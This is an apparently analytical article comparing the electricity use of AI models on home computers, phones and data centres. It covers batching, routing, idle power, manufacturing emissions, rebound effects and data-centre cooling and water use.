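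The energy saved by batching depends partly on the software. In the simplest kind of batching, a fixed group of requests starts together and the software pads short prompts to the length of the longest. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (*Understanding Efficiency*, 2026) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 and found that the energy savings during decoding levelled off at about four requests. With continuous batching, a new request joins at the next token and leaves when its answer is complete. Switching from one request at a time to a server program that uses continuous batching cut the energy per request from 0.12 watt-hours to 0.0096, a factor of 12.5, though some of this came from other improvements in the program.

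Delavande and colleagues also report a hundredfold reduction when requests arrive exactly half a second apart, but that figure is hard to believe. They put the same GPU's idle power at about 120 watts, so idling for half a second would use 60 joules (0.017 watt-hours), which is 15 times the energy they report for an entire request.

Batching helps least when the prompt is long and the answer short. During prefill the chip already works on many tokens at once, so it gains little from adding other users' prompts. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) had models write ten tokens. A batch of 16 cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.3 with a 512-token prompt, but by a factor of only 1.17 with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Someone who asks for a one-line verdict on a long contract therefore benefits from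 the data centre's faster chip but hardly at all from sharing it with other users.

These results also show why energy per token can be misleading. When Vellaisamy and colleagues lengthened a small Llama model's answers from 10 tokens to 512, the energy per token fell by 90 percent, but the total energy for the batch rose fivefold. The energy per token fell because the energy used to process the prompt was spread over more tokens.

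Long answers leave room for fewer users at once, because each user's growing cache takes up memory. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on ordinary conversations, and on problems with reasoning switched on. The reasoning answers were 11 times as long and cut the largest possible batch from 512 to 128, which doubled the energy per token. An average answer took 95 joules (0.026 watt-hours) in conversation and 2,192 joules (0.61 watt-hours) in problem solving.

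In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens go to different experts, so a batch has to read more of the weights than a lone request does. Niu and colleagues warn that their formula therefore doesn't apply to these models. Batching still helps these models a great deal in practice. Vellaisamy and colleagues attribute this to the overhead of selecting experts and running many small calculations, which is high for a lone request but is spread over more tokens in a batch.

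Larger batches on a shared server use less electricity per token, but Chung and colleagues found that each user waits longer between tokens as the batch grows. An operator who promises very fast answers therefore has to run smaller batches and use more electricity per token, and a service with few customers may not be able to fill a batch. A company that rents an accelerator for its own small staff can leave nearly as much of its capacity idle as someone with a computer at home.

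### Home chips

Zähl and colleagues' measurements of speed and power on their gaming card imply that Mistral-7B used between 1.1 and 2.3 joules per token for one user. In the worked example, a server chip running a model of similar size for 16 users needs 0.24 joules per token, even though the model's weights take up more than three times as much memory as the compressed copy on the gaming card.

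The choice of chip seems to affect energy use less than batching does. Yang and Armour ran the same models at full batches on the DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer, on a workstation card (Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000) and on the GH200 server chip. Counting the whole processor package, including memory, the DGX Spark used about the same energy as the workstation card and about 1.4 times as much as the GH200. That difference is far smaller than the average sixfold increase from handling one request at a time.

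A household can therefore recover some of the gain by giving its computer several tasks at once. An agent that reads eight documents in parallel forms a batch of eight without other users, which in the worked example would cut the energy per token from 3.15 joules to 0.44. The caches for all eight tasks have to fit in the device's memory. A person who asks one question at a time gets no such benefit.

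Models that don't fit entirely in fast memory use even more energy per answer. Yang and Armour ran two large models on a GH200 with 57 and 91 percent of their weights in slower memory. The runs took 7 to 19 times as long as expected for models that fit, and used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token. Time and energy probably increase similarly on a PC that keeps part of a model in ordinary memory or on its solid-state drive.

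Storing weights with fewer bits doesn't always reduce energy as much as it reduces memory. Delavande and colleagues found that an 8-bit format often used two to three times as much energy per decoded token as the uncompressed weights, because the software had to unpack the numbers each time. In the Chung study, 8-bit models used more energy than 16-bit ones in all seven comparisons at batches of 8 to 16, but less in 11 of 12 at batches above 64. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that going from 16 bits to 4 cut energy by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Software probably explains much of the difference between these results, so a home user can't assume that a 4-bit model uses a quarter of the energy of a 16-bit one.

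Chip power readings from different makers need careful comparison because they may cover different hardware. The sensor on an Nvidia card covers the whole board, including the memory, while readings from a personal computer's processor may cover only the graphics part. On the DGX Spark, Yang and Armour found that the GPU reading missed 41 percent of the energy the full package used, and by that reading alone the machine looked better than the GH200. GPU readings also leave out the server's other parts. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TokenPowerBench*, report that GPUs typically account for more than 60 percent of a server's energy.

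### A million questions for local models

The largest comparison of local and data-centre AI is *Intelligence per Watt*, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford and the AI cloud company Together AI. They gathered about a million questions: 500,000 prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, 500,000 reasoning problems, and 38,500 questions from two difficult exams. Each was a single question with no follow-up, at most 32,000 characters long.

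They gave these questions to more than 20 models that they class as local, meaning that each uses at most 20 billion active parameters per token. These include gpt-oss-120b, which needs more memory than most laptops have. An exam answer counted as correct if it matched the official one. The ChatGPT prompts have no official answers, so another AI model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as a success.

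The best single local model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 71.3 percent of the questions, including 88.9 percent of the chat questions and 64.9 percent of the reasoning problems. Gpt-oss-20b, which fits on an ordinary laptop with enough memory, averaged 66.7 percent across the four sets. The best closed model in the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 80.3 percent.

The study's best-known figure is that local models can answer 88.7 percent of the questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted a question as answered if any of the local models succeeded. No user could do this, because it means knowing in advance which model will be right. The method also favours the local models, since there were over 20 of them and only three closed ones. If 20 models guessed at random on one of the exams, which offers ten options per question, at least one would be right 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).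 Real models don't guess at random, and most of the million questions weren't multiple choice, but the calculation shows how much counting any model's correct answer can raise the score. The 71.3 percent figure is a better guide to what one person with one good model would experience.

Even choosing the best local model for each prompt in hindsight left large gaps. At least one local model succeeded on 99 percent of the chat prompts about architecture and engineering, but on only about 41 percent of the reasoning problems in the same field.

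#### Per watt and per joule

The study uses two measures of efficiency:

accuracy per watt = share of successful answers ÷ average power

accuracy per joule = share of successful answers ÷ average energy per question

Accuracy per watt ignores how long an answer takes, so it can favour a slow machine even if that machine uses more energy per answer. In a small additional test with agents, Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the model MiniMax-M2.5 on a set of assistant tasks, once on an Apple desktop with an M4 Max chip and once on eight H100s. The Mac drew 305 watts for 52 seconds per task, using 15.7 kilojoules, while the H100s drew 1,558 watts for 4.7 seconds, using 7.3 kilojoules. The Mac succeeded on 14.2 percent of the tasks and the H100s on 16.4 percent. The Mac therefore scored more than four times better on accuracy per watt, although it used more than twice as much energy per task and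 succeeded slightly less often.

For the electricity used per answer, accuracy per joule is the right measure.

The choice between measuring per watt and per joule also affects how much progress the study reports. Per watt, the best combination of local model and chip improved by a factor of 5.3 between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better hardware 1.7. Per joule, it improved by a factor of 18, with hardware contributing 5.9. The hardware gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the card used to represent 2023 was already several years old.

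#### One request and sixty-four

Running the same models one request at a time, the M4 Max used 1.6 to 2.3 times as much energy as Nvidia's B200 and 6.5 to 7.4 times as much as SambaNova's SN40L, a specialised data-centre chip. These ratios come from accuracy per joule, and accuracy was the same on all three chips.

Most of the main comparisons use single requests, which suits a home computer but is an unusual way to run a B200. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues raised the B200's batch size to 64, its accuracy per joule rose by another factor of 11 to 20. With Qwen3-8B, the energy per question fell from 6,449 joules to 548, because the chip's power rose only from 255 watts to 883 while it handled 64 requests at once.

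The study doesn't combine these two results, but dividing its figures for the batched B200 by those for the M4 Max gives a rough estimate of the overall gap, about 28 times for Qwen3-8B and 31 times for gpt-oss-120b. By the study's numbers, an average question to Qwen3-8B took about 4.2 watt-hours on the M4 Max and 0.15 on the batched B200. Both are high for a chatbot because many of the questions called for long reasoning.

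These ratios could be wrong in either direction. The study measured only the graphics part of the Mac's chip, while its B200 reading included memory. If the omission is as large as on the DGX Spark, the true ratio is closer to 50. But the study may also have overstated the Mac's energy use, which would make the gap smaller. Its published scores imply that the M4 Max drew between 170 and 350 watts, well above what this chip normally uses. The overstatement would have to be about thirtyfold for the Mac to match the B200.

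All the models in the main study date from October 2025 or earlier, and newer ones will have raised the share of questions that a home computer can answer. They are less likely to have changed the effect of batching, which comes from sharing the weights among requests.

#### Phones

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested an iPhone 16 Pro running a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B. The phone drew 9.5 watts and took 37 seconds per question, or about 350 joules. Running the same model, the M4 Max drew 240 watts and took 3.5 seconds, or about 840 joules. The phone was seven times better per watt and twice as good per joule. It succeeded on 38 percent of the questions, compared with 44.5 percent for the Mac, partly because of differences in how the software compressed the model.

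The phone's accuracy per joule is almost the same as the figure for Qwen3-8B on a batched B200, but the two can't be compared directly because the phone answered a different selection of questions. Judging by the energy figures, these questions probably needed much shorter answers. The M4 Max appears in both tests, so it allows a fairer comparison. If the phone is twice as efficient as the Mac and the batched B200 is about 28 times as efficient as the Mac, the B200 is roughly 14 times as efficient as the phone. This is also an estimate from the study's ratios, and it mixes two different models.

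A phone can still be a sensible place for easy questions. At 350 joules each, ten of them take about one watt-hour.

### Does hybrid routing save 64 percent?

Hybrid routing might combine the advantages of local models and data centres. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated such a system handling 80.2 million questions over a day. Four small models ran on M4 Max computers, one request at a time. The large model, Qwen3-235B, ran on H200 chips in batches of 16.

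With a perfect router, which always predicts correctly whether a small model will succeed, 80.7 percent of the questions went to the small models and the system used 80.4 percent less energy than if the large model had answered everything. With a router that is right 80 percent of the time, the saving was 64.3 percent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call this accuracy realistic, citing earlier work in which routers reached 70 to 85 percent, but they didn't test a router of their own.

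The simulated router also sends every misrouted question to the large model, so the answer is still good and only the energy saving is lost. The result is therefore almost exactly 80 percent of the perfect router's saving. A real router would sometimes send a hard question to the small model. The user would then get a poor answer, or the system would have to detect the failure and run the question again, using energy for both runs.

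#### What the small models use

A larger problem lies in the energy of the small models themselves. The saving should follow roughly from this formula:

saving ≈ share of questions moved × (1 − energy of a small-model answer ÷ energy of a large-model answer)

Moving 80.7 percent of the questions saved 80.4 percent of the energy, so an answer from a small model must have used only about 0.4 percent as much energy as one from a large model. Easy questions have shorter answers, which may explain part of this. Even so, the simulation seems to treat the Macs' electricity use as close to zero, which doesn't fit the several watt-hours per question implied elsewhere in the same study.

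Measurements from other studies give a more cautious estimate. Yang and Armour found that a version of Qwen3-235B used about 3 joules per token on eight H100s at full batches. Mistral-7B used between 1.1 and 2.3 joules on the home gaming card. Chung and colleagues measured 0.15 to 0.31 joules for Qwen 3 32B in full batches on a B200, although that model is larger than any of the four local ones in the simulation. If the 80-percent router moves 64.6 percent of the questions and all answers are equally long, the savings come out as follows:

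| Where the small model runs | Energy per token (joules) | Saving compared with the large model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Home gaming card, one user | 1.1–2.3 | About 15–40 percent |
| Data centre, full batches | 0.15–0.31 | About 60 percent |

No study has measured these savings directly. The calculation combines different models, chips and tests, and covers only the chips' energy use. The order of the two rows is more reliable than the exact numbers. The home figure may be too generous, since newer chips also run the large model more efficiently. Chung and colleagues found that a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B used 82 percent less energy per token on B200s than on H100s at the same speed limit. A reduction of that size would bring the large model's energy use below the gaming card's.

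*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon et al.) likewise attributes the saving mainly to smaller models, and explicitly not to more efficient local hardware. An operator can run the same router and small models in a data centre and keep the benefit of batching. Moving easy questions to people's homes reduces the load on data centres but probably increases the total electricity used to answer them.

Choosing a less demanding model saves energy wherever it runs. Yang and Armour compared 82 set-ups and found that most used several times as much energy as another that scored at least as well. In every size class they tested, at least one model with reasoning switched off came within five points of the top score while using a sixth to a quarter of the energy. Someone running models on a laptop can make that choice for each question, while users of a commercial chatbot often leave it to the provider.

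## Idle time, buildings, manufacture and extra use

A data centre powers ordinary processors, memory, fans and cooling plant as well as its accelerators, and its operator keeps spare machines on in case demand rises. A home computer needs less of this, but it may be idle for most of the day. Making either machine also causes emissions. Counting all of this narrows the data centre's advantage, and a company server that is idle most of the time can use more electricity per answer than a desktop computer.

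### Cooling and idle machines

The usual measure of a building's overhead is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = electricity used by the whole facility ÷ electricity used by its computers

At a PUE of 1.5, every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers requires another half a kilowatt-hour for cooling, power conversion and lighting. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) lists the values that large operators publish: 1.09 for Google, 1.14 for Amazon's cloud and 1.17 for Microsoft. Smaller operators have higher values, and a 2024 Uptime Institute survey, which 526 operators answered, found an average of 1.56. A computer in a living room has a PUE close to 1, unless an air conditioner has to remove its heat.

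A building full of idle servers can still have an excellent PUE, because the electricity that idle servers draw counts as computer use. That waste depends on utilisation, the share of time in which the hardware is doing useful work. If U is the utilisation and p is the idle power as a fraction of the working power, then

total energy ÷ energy spent working = 1 + p × (1 − U) ÷ U

The last term accounts for idling, since each hour of work comes with (1 − U) ÷ U idle hours. No AI provider discloses p, so Llopis-Garcia assumes 0.3. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede, 2025) uses the same fraction for conventional servers, based on measurements. With p at 0.3, idling adds 10 percent to the energy spent working at 75 percent utilisation, and 70 percent at 30 percent utilisation. At 1 percent utilisation, the server uses about 31 times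 as much energy as the work needs.

Published test results mostly come from the favourable end of this range. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026), benchmarks often assume highly utilised machines, whereas company deployments may have substantial idle periods.

Home computers have very low utilisation, but some draw very little power when idle. Geerling, in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, measured less than 10 watts for an idle Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) gives a peak of about 200 watts for the same type of machine when it runs a language model. Running the model for 15 minutes a day would therefore use at most 50 watt-hours, and leaving the machine idle for the rest of the day would use up to about 240.

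Whether those 240 watt-hours should be attributed to AI depends on why the computer is on. If its owner would have left it on anyway, the answers add only their own 50 watt-hours. If the computer goes to sleep, it avoids most of the idle energy use. If the owner keeps it on only so that a model is always available, all of the idle energy should be attributed to the model.

### Google's measurement of a Gemini prompt

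*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete measurement of a commercial chatbot, Google's Gemini app. The Google team metered electricity at the power supplies of the machines behind the app, including machines that ran supporting models for tasks such as routing prompts, and divided the energy by the number of prompts.

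In May 2025, the median text prompt in Google's data centres used 0.24 watt-hours. The accelerators used 0.14 of this, the servers' ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and other building overhead 0.02. The total was about 1.7 times what the accelerators used. Counting only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of the data centres reduced the figure to 0.10 watt-hours. A benchmark on a busy chip can therefore miss more than half of the electricity that a real service uses.

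In the earlier chip comparison, an M4 Max used about 28 times as much energy per question as a fully batched B200. Multiplying the B200's energy by the factor of 1.7 to include its share of overhead gives a rough ratio of 16. A less efficient operator might use 50 percent more energy for the rest of the server and 20 percent more for idling, and have a PUE of 1.56. Together, these multiply the chip's energy by 2.8 and reduce the ratio to 10. The calculation adds no energy for the rest of the Mac, and it relies on that study's method of measuring the Mac's power, which is open to doubt. Even so, ordinary data-centre overhead seems far too small to cancel the benefit of batching.

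Google's idle share might be too low for this purpose. Llopis-Garcia points out that it covers only machines Google has set aside for the same model and leaves out spare capacity elsewhere in the fleet. Llopis-Garcia cites a model by Oviedo and colleagues in which daily swings in demand and backup machines together add about 19 percent.

The median also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose a median because a small number of prompts, from little-used models or with very high token counts, use a disproportionate amount of energy. Someone who submits long documents or asks for lengthy reasoning can't assume that their prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each. The figure also excludes training, the user's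 own device and the external network.

No provider seems to have published a comparable measurement since. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had disclosed how its models compare in energy use. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, but Elsworth and colleagues note that he didn't explain what the figure included.

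Outsiders therefore have to estimate, and without metered data they cannot settle their disagreement about whether the estimates are too high or too low. *Energy Use of AI Inference*, a modelling study from Microsoft, argues that many public estimates are too high because they extrapolate from limited benchmarks. Llopis-Garcia's calculation for mid-sized models was below the published estimates by a factor of 2.4 to 7.2, and Llopis-Garcia concludes that this calculation is more likely too low than too high.

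### The Mac Studio and the shared cloud

Leitch, who ran very large models on a 512 GB Mac Studio, also compared the computer's electricity use with that of cloud models. The comparison is a scenario based on Leitch's timings of the answers, power figures from other sources and an assumed answer length of about 800 tokens.

For the Mac, the calculation multiplies an assumed 140 watts by the measured time and adds 2 percent for cooling. Kimi K2.5 took 150 seconds per query, which gives 5.9 watt-hours. The slowest version of DeepSeek V3.2 took 260 seconds, which gives 10.3 watt-hours. For the cloud, Leitch assumed 2 watt-hours per thousand output tokens, which gives 1.6 watt-hours per query for every model. By this estimate, the Mac uses 3.7 to 6.4 times as much electricity per query. The gap widens when the electricity used for failed answers is included, because the Mac then uses 7.8 to 17.3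 watt-hours per correct answer and the cloud uses 1.8 or 1.9.

The Mac's figures may be somewhat low. At Apple's peak of 200 watts, the same answers would take 8 to 14 watt-hours, although average power is probably below the peak.

The cloud figure is less reliable because it is the same for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro took three times as long as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the estimate for both is 1.6 watt-hours. Leitch puts the uncertainty at 50 percent either way, and even the upper end would be less than half the lowest Mac figure. But if a cloud model wrote 3,000 tokens, most of them hidden reasoning, it would use 6 watt-hours at the assumed rate of 2 watt-hours per thousand tokens, about as much as Kimi on the Mac. That rate may be too high. Llopis-Garcia's inputs for the largest open-weight models imply about 0.9 watt-hours per thousand tokens, including idle machines and cooling.

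A smaller model makes the comparison more relevant to an ordinary user. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) divides Apple's peak power figures by its measured speeds for a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. This gives at most 15 joules per token for an M5 Ultra, or about 2 watt-hours for a 500-token answer. Adolf expects 4-bit weights to cut this by a factor of three to four, to roughly 0.5 to 0.7 watt-hours. That is still two to three times the energy of Google's median prompt, though the figures cover different models and probably different answer lengths.

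### The Mac Studio and a company's own server

More surprisingly, Leitch concludes that the Mac is about twice as efficient as a GPU server that a company owns and uses only 30 percent of the time. The paper gives 19 watt-hours per query for the Mac and 37 for the server.

Both numbers are wrong by the paper's own inputs. The Mac calculation divides 140 watts by 0.3, as if the machine drew full power even when idle, although Leitch puts its idle power at 25 watts. Counting idle power properly gives:

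Mac: (0.3 × 140 + 0.7 × 25) × 150 ÷ 3,600 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 8.3 watt-hours

For the server, Leitch assumes 5,600 watts when working, 2,500 when idle and 5 seconds per query. The paper's formula is correct, but its result isn't:

server: (0.3 × 5,600 + 0.7 × 2,500) × 5 ÷ 3,600 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 15.9 watt-hours

The two mistakes nearly cancel, so the Mac still wins by almost two to one.

The specification of the server in this scenario is also odd. Leitch describes it as having two H100 chips, but these are rated at 700 watts each, and Llopis-Garcia identifies 5.6 kilowatts as the rating of a tray of eight. Two H100s have 160 GB of memory in total, too little for the 250 GB copy of Kimi K2.5 that ran on the Mac. A real server for this model would need more chips, so it would draw more power but also answer faster.

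#### Five seconds of server time

Most of the result rests on the assumption that each query occupies the whole server for 5 seconds. A user may wait much longer than that without using more of the server. If the server works on 20 queries together and finishes them all in 20 seconds, each query has taken up only one second of server time. With Leitch's other inputs unchanged, the server's energy per query is proportional to this time:

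| Server time per query (seconds) | Server (watt-hours per query) | Mac (watt-hours per query) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| 3.4 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 2.6 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.3 |

The Mac's advantage disappears at 2.6 seconds, or at about 2.1 seconds if the server's building has a PUE of 1.25.

Llopis-Garcia's data suggest that a server with eight H100s running one of the largest open-weight models produces about 2,600 tokens a second with full batches, so an 800-token answer takes up about 0.3 seconds of server time. If the server were 11 times slower when handling one request at a time, as in the batching comparison described earlier, the answer would take about 3.4 seconds. Leitch's 5 seconds is therefore fairly close for a server with a single user, but about 16 times too long for a full one. These are rough estimates from different models, and 2,600 tokens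 a second is close to a best case.

Utilisation matters less here than Leitch suggests. The paper puts the break-even point between the server and the Mac at 85 to 90 percent utilisation, but this doesn't follow from its inputs, which give 7.8 watt-hours for the server and 5.8 for the Mac even at 100 percent. The server could catch up by working on several queries at once.

The paper's other comparison treats the two sides unequally. For 100,000 queries a day, Leitch compares 174 Macs drawing 24 kilowatts with 12 servers drawing 110 kilowatts. All the Macs would have to work nonstop, while six servers would be enough at 5 seconds per query. Using the working and idle power from the 30 percent scenario, the 12 servers would average about 48 kilowatts, about twice as much as the Macs, rather than 4.5 times as much.

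#### A small office

At 30 percent utilisation, the Mac processes about 170 queries a day and the server about 5,200, so comparing them at that level also means comparing very different workloads.

If an office made only 170 queries a day, a dedicated server would be busy about 1 percent of the time. Idling alone would use nearly 60 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 350 watt-hours per query. Faster chips and better batching would hardly help, because the server would use almost all of its electricity while idle. The Mac would still use about 8 watt-hours per query, and Leitch's estimate for the shared cloud is 1.6.

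The case for the Mac is therefore strongest when an organisation has few requests and needs to keep them on its own premises. The shared cloud would use less electricity to handle the same office's requests because other customers keep its servers busy.

### Emissions from manufacture

Mining, chip fabrication and assembly cause emissions whether or not anyone uses the finished machine. To compare them with emissions from electricity, one can divide them over the answers that the machine produces:

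manufacturing emissions per answer = emissions from making the machine × share due to AI ÷ answers over its life

For a server with eight H100-class chips, Llopis-Garcia uses figures of 3,300 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for manufacture and 672 kilograms for transport, based on reports by Dell. Carbon dioxide equivalent is a unit that combines greenhouse gases according to their warming effect. If the server is in use 75 percent of the time over five years and produces 2,600 tokens a second, it can generate about 770 million answers of 400 tokens.

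The table compares this with a home computer. Its 300 kilograms is a round number for illustration, not a manufacturer's figure.

| Machine | Answers over five years | Manufacturing emissions per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Home computer already owned | Any number | None, unless AI use leads to earlier replacement |
| Home computer bought for AI, 20 answers a day | 36,500 | 8.2 grams |
| Home computer bought for AI, 1,000 answers a day | 1.8 million | 0.16 grams |
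| Eight-GPU server, busy 75 percent of the time | 770 million | 0.005 grams |
| Eight-GPU server in an office with 170 queries a day | 310,000 | 13 grams |

A watt-hour of electricity causes about 0.48 grams of emissions at the world-average rate that Llopis-Garcia uses. If an answer at home takes one watt-hour and someone buys a computer for 20 answers a day, manufacturing the computer causes 17 times the emissions of its electricity use. The two are equal at about 340 answers a day. For most private users, manufacture therefore causes much higher emissions than electricity use.

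If the computer was already on the desk, its manufacture is not a reason to avoid running a model on it. Other cases are harder, such as when someone replaces a working laptop two years early to get more memory. The early replacement is then part of the environmental impact of using AI, even if the new laptop also does everything the old one did.

Manufacture adds little to the footprint of a busy server. For mid-sized models, Llopis-Garcia attributes 3.34 grams per million tokens to manufacture and transport, about 3 percent of the roughly 119 grams for running the model, including electricity and construction of the data centre. Manufacture makes up a larger share of Google's footprint, partly because Google buys clean energy and counts those purchases. Elsworth and colleagues attribute roughly 0.033 grams to a median prompt, of which 0.010 comes mainly from making the hardware. If they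 had used the average emissions of the local grids instead, the electricity alone would have come to about 0.08 grams.

Building the data centre also adds little to emissions. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede use an estimate of 2,400 tonnes of emissions for building and maintaining a one-megawatt data centre over 20 years. If it ran at full power throughout, this would be about 14 grams per kilowatt-hour. Llopis-Garcia uses about 8 grams, compared with 483 for world-average electricity. These emissions matter more where the electricity is very clean.

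The location of the electricity supply can matter as much as the choice of machine. Llopis-Garcia finds that the footprint of the same tokens varies ninefold between regions. A home computer on a clean grid could therefore cause fewer emissions than a gas-powered data centre, even if the home computer uses several times as much electricity. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, a tool for estimating the footprint of commercial models, assumes on-site gas generation by default, at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour.

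### Extra use

Total electricity use is the energy per answer multiplied by the number of answers, and people may ask for more answers when each one becomes cheaper. Economists call this a rebound effect. Sending easy questions to small models in a data centre might save about 60 percent of the energy per answer, but total use would not fall if people asked two and a half times as many questions.

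An increase of that size is easy to imagine, because some ways of using a model take far more energy than others. Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, estimated in September 2026 that a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and that a heavy agent session uses more than 100 times as much. For closed models, these estimates are based on tests of similar open-weight models. Yang and Armour measured the effect of reasoning directly and found that, across 44 comparisons, switching it on multiplied a model's energy use by about 3.7 on average.

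Efficiency gains haven't stopped total use from growing at Google. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy per median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, with model improvements contributing a factor of 23. They also report that Google's electricity consumption grew from 2023 to 2024. This is consistent with a rebound but doesn't demonstrate one, because the periods overlap only partly and the total includes training, search and everything else Google's computers do. Many of the additional prompts may also have come from new users who would have arrived anyway.

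Llopis-Garcia cites an International Energy Agency forecast that AI-focused data centres will more than triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, to about 465 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The forecast doesn't separate growth caused by cheaper answers from other growth.

There is even less evidence for local models. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* describes a writer whose agents run on a Mac Studio and continuously scan a workspace for new notes and sources to file. If such a machine drew a constant 200 watts, it would use 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day, the same as 20,000 median Gemini prompts. Over a year it would use about 1,750 kilowatt-hours, roughly half the figure Adolf gives for a German household. If the agents were active only a tenth of the time and the Mac idled at 10 watts, it would use about 250 kilowatt-hours a year.

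Owners of local hardware have little financial reason to limit extra use. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, an answer that takes 2 watt-hours costs 0.04 cents. A programmer who pays a cloud provider for every token might hesitate to let an agent reread a whole project each hour, but might not after buying a Mac to run the model locally. This seems plausible, but it is conjecture. No study seems to have tested it properly by tracking the same people's use before and after they moved to local models.

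Owning the hardware could also limit a heavy user's consumption, even if it encourages a light user to ask for more. A home computer has a fixed maximum power and produces tokens slowly, whereas a cloud service can run many agents for one customer at once. Many cloud subscribers also pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra question costs them nothing either.

### When each arrangement uses less

The table compares arrangements for the same amount of work, except where it says otherwise.

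| Situation | What probably uses less | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| One person asks occasional questions, with a similar model available at home and in the cloud | Shared data centre | A data centre with few users and small batches |
| A small model on a phone or laptop can answer a question that would otherwise go to a very large model | The device, if its owner already has it | A cloud provider that also sends easy questions to a small model |
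| An office with a few hundred requests a day wants its own hardware | A desktop computer, not a GPU server | Sharing the server with other offices |
| A company has enough simultaneous requests to fill its own server | The GPU server, not a group of desktop computers | More than about 2 to 3 seconds of server time per request |
| A cloud company puts a server at a household and keeps it as busy as one in a data centre | About equal | The cooling needed at each site, and gaps in demand |
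| Someone would have to buy a computer to run AI | Shared data centre, especially once manufacture counts | Several hundred answers a day, or heavy use of the computer for other purposes |
| An agent runs all day | Shared data centre | A slow home computer that limits how much the agent does |
| The home has clean electricity and the data centre burns gas | Possibly the home computer, for emissions but not for electricity | A large gap in energy per answer |

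## Where the heat goes

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. A 100-megawatt data centre therefore gives off about 100 megawatts of heat, as would 100,000 household servers drawing one kilowatt each. For the same electricity use, spreading the computers out changes where the heat appears and how concentrated it is, but not the total. If a home computer uses more electricity per answer than a data centre, it also produces more heat per answer.

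Data centres are hard to cool because they stack their servers in cabinets called racks, which concentrates the heat. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, cite an estimate of up to 130 kilowatts for a next-generation AI rack, nearly 19 times the 2021 level. That is like running almost 90 portable heaters in a cupboard. A desktop computer that draws 200 watts needs only its own fans to stay cool, and its heat escapes through the walls and windows of the house.

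### How a data centre removes heat

In an air-cooled data centre, fans blow cool air through the servers, and the warmed air then passes over coils of cold water. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, cools this water again and passes the heat to equipment outdoors. Chillers use a lot of electricity, and air conditioning can raise a data centre's energy consumption by as much as a third, according to *Imperial College additional evidence*. When the weather is cool enough, operators can switch the chillers off and use outdoor air to remove the heat, which engineers call free cooling.

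Air holds little heat, so cooling a dense rack would take an impractical amount of air. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the limit for air cooling alone at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. Many AI servers therefore use liquid cooling, in which pumps push water or another coolant through metal plates that touch the chips. The liquid carries the heat to a dry cooler (a large radiator with fans) or to an evaporative cooler, which also sprays water over the pipes.

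Zhang and colleagues simulated these systems using weather data from 57 cities. At typical operating temperatures, liquid cooling used 25 to 56 percent less energy than air cooling. With free cooling all year and efficient power equipment, a facility could reach a PUE (its total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use) of 1.07 or 1.08. Real facilities will probably do somewhat worse than this best case.

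Liquid cooling saves energy partly because chips can tolerate fairly warm coolant, which allows free cooling in hotter places. In the simulations, evaporative equipment could provide free cooling almost year-round in every climate zone with coolant at 33 °C, while dry coolers needed coolant at 49 °C.

Warmer coolant can also increase a facility's total electricity use while improving its PUE. Hotter chips leak more current, so the servers draw more power, and that extra power counts as computing. Zhang and colleagues found that, with evaporative equipment, total electricity use was lowest with coolant at 21 °C in San Francisco and 31 °C in Hong Kong, although the cooling system's share kept falling at higher temperatures.

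### Water

Evaporating a litre of water carries away nearly 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat. A data centre that got rid of all its heat this way would evaporate about 1.5 litres for every kilowatt-hour its computers used. In the simulations, evaporative systems consumed between 0.38 and 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour, with the highest figures in hot, dry climates. Spraying water only when the temperature was above 20 °C, rather than above 1 °C, cut the median from 1.21 litres to 0.37.

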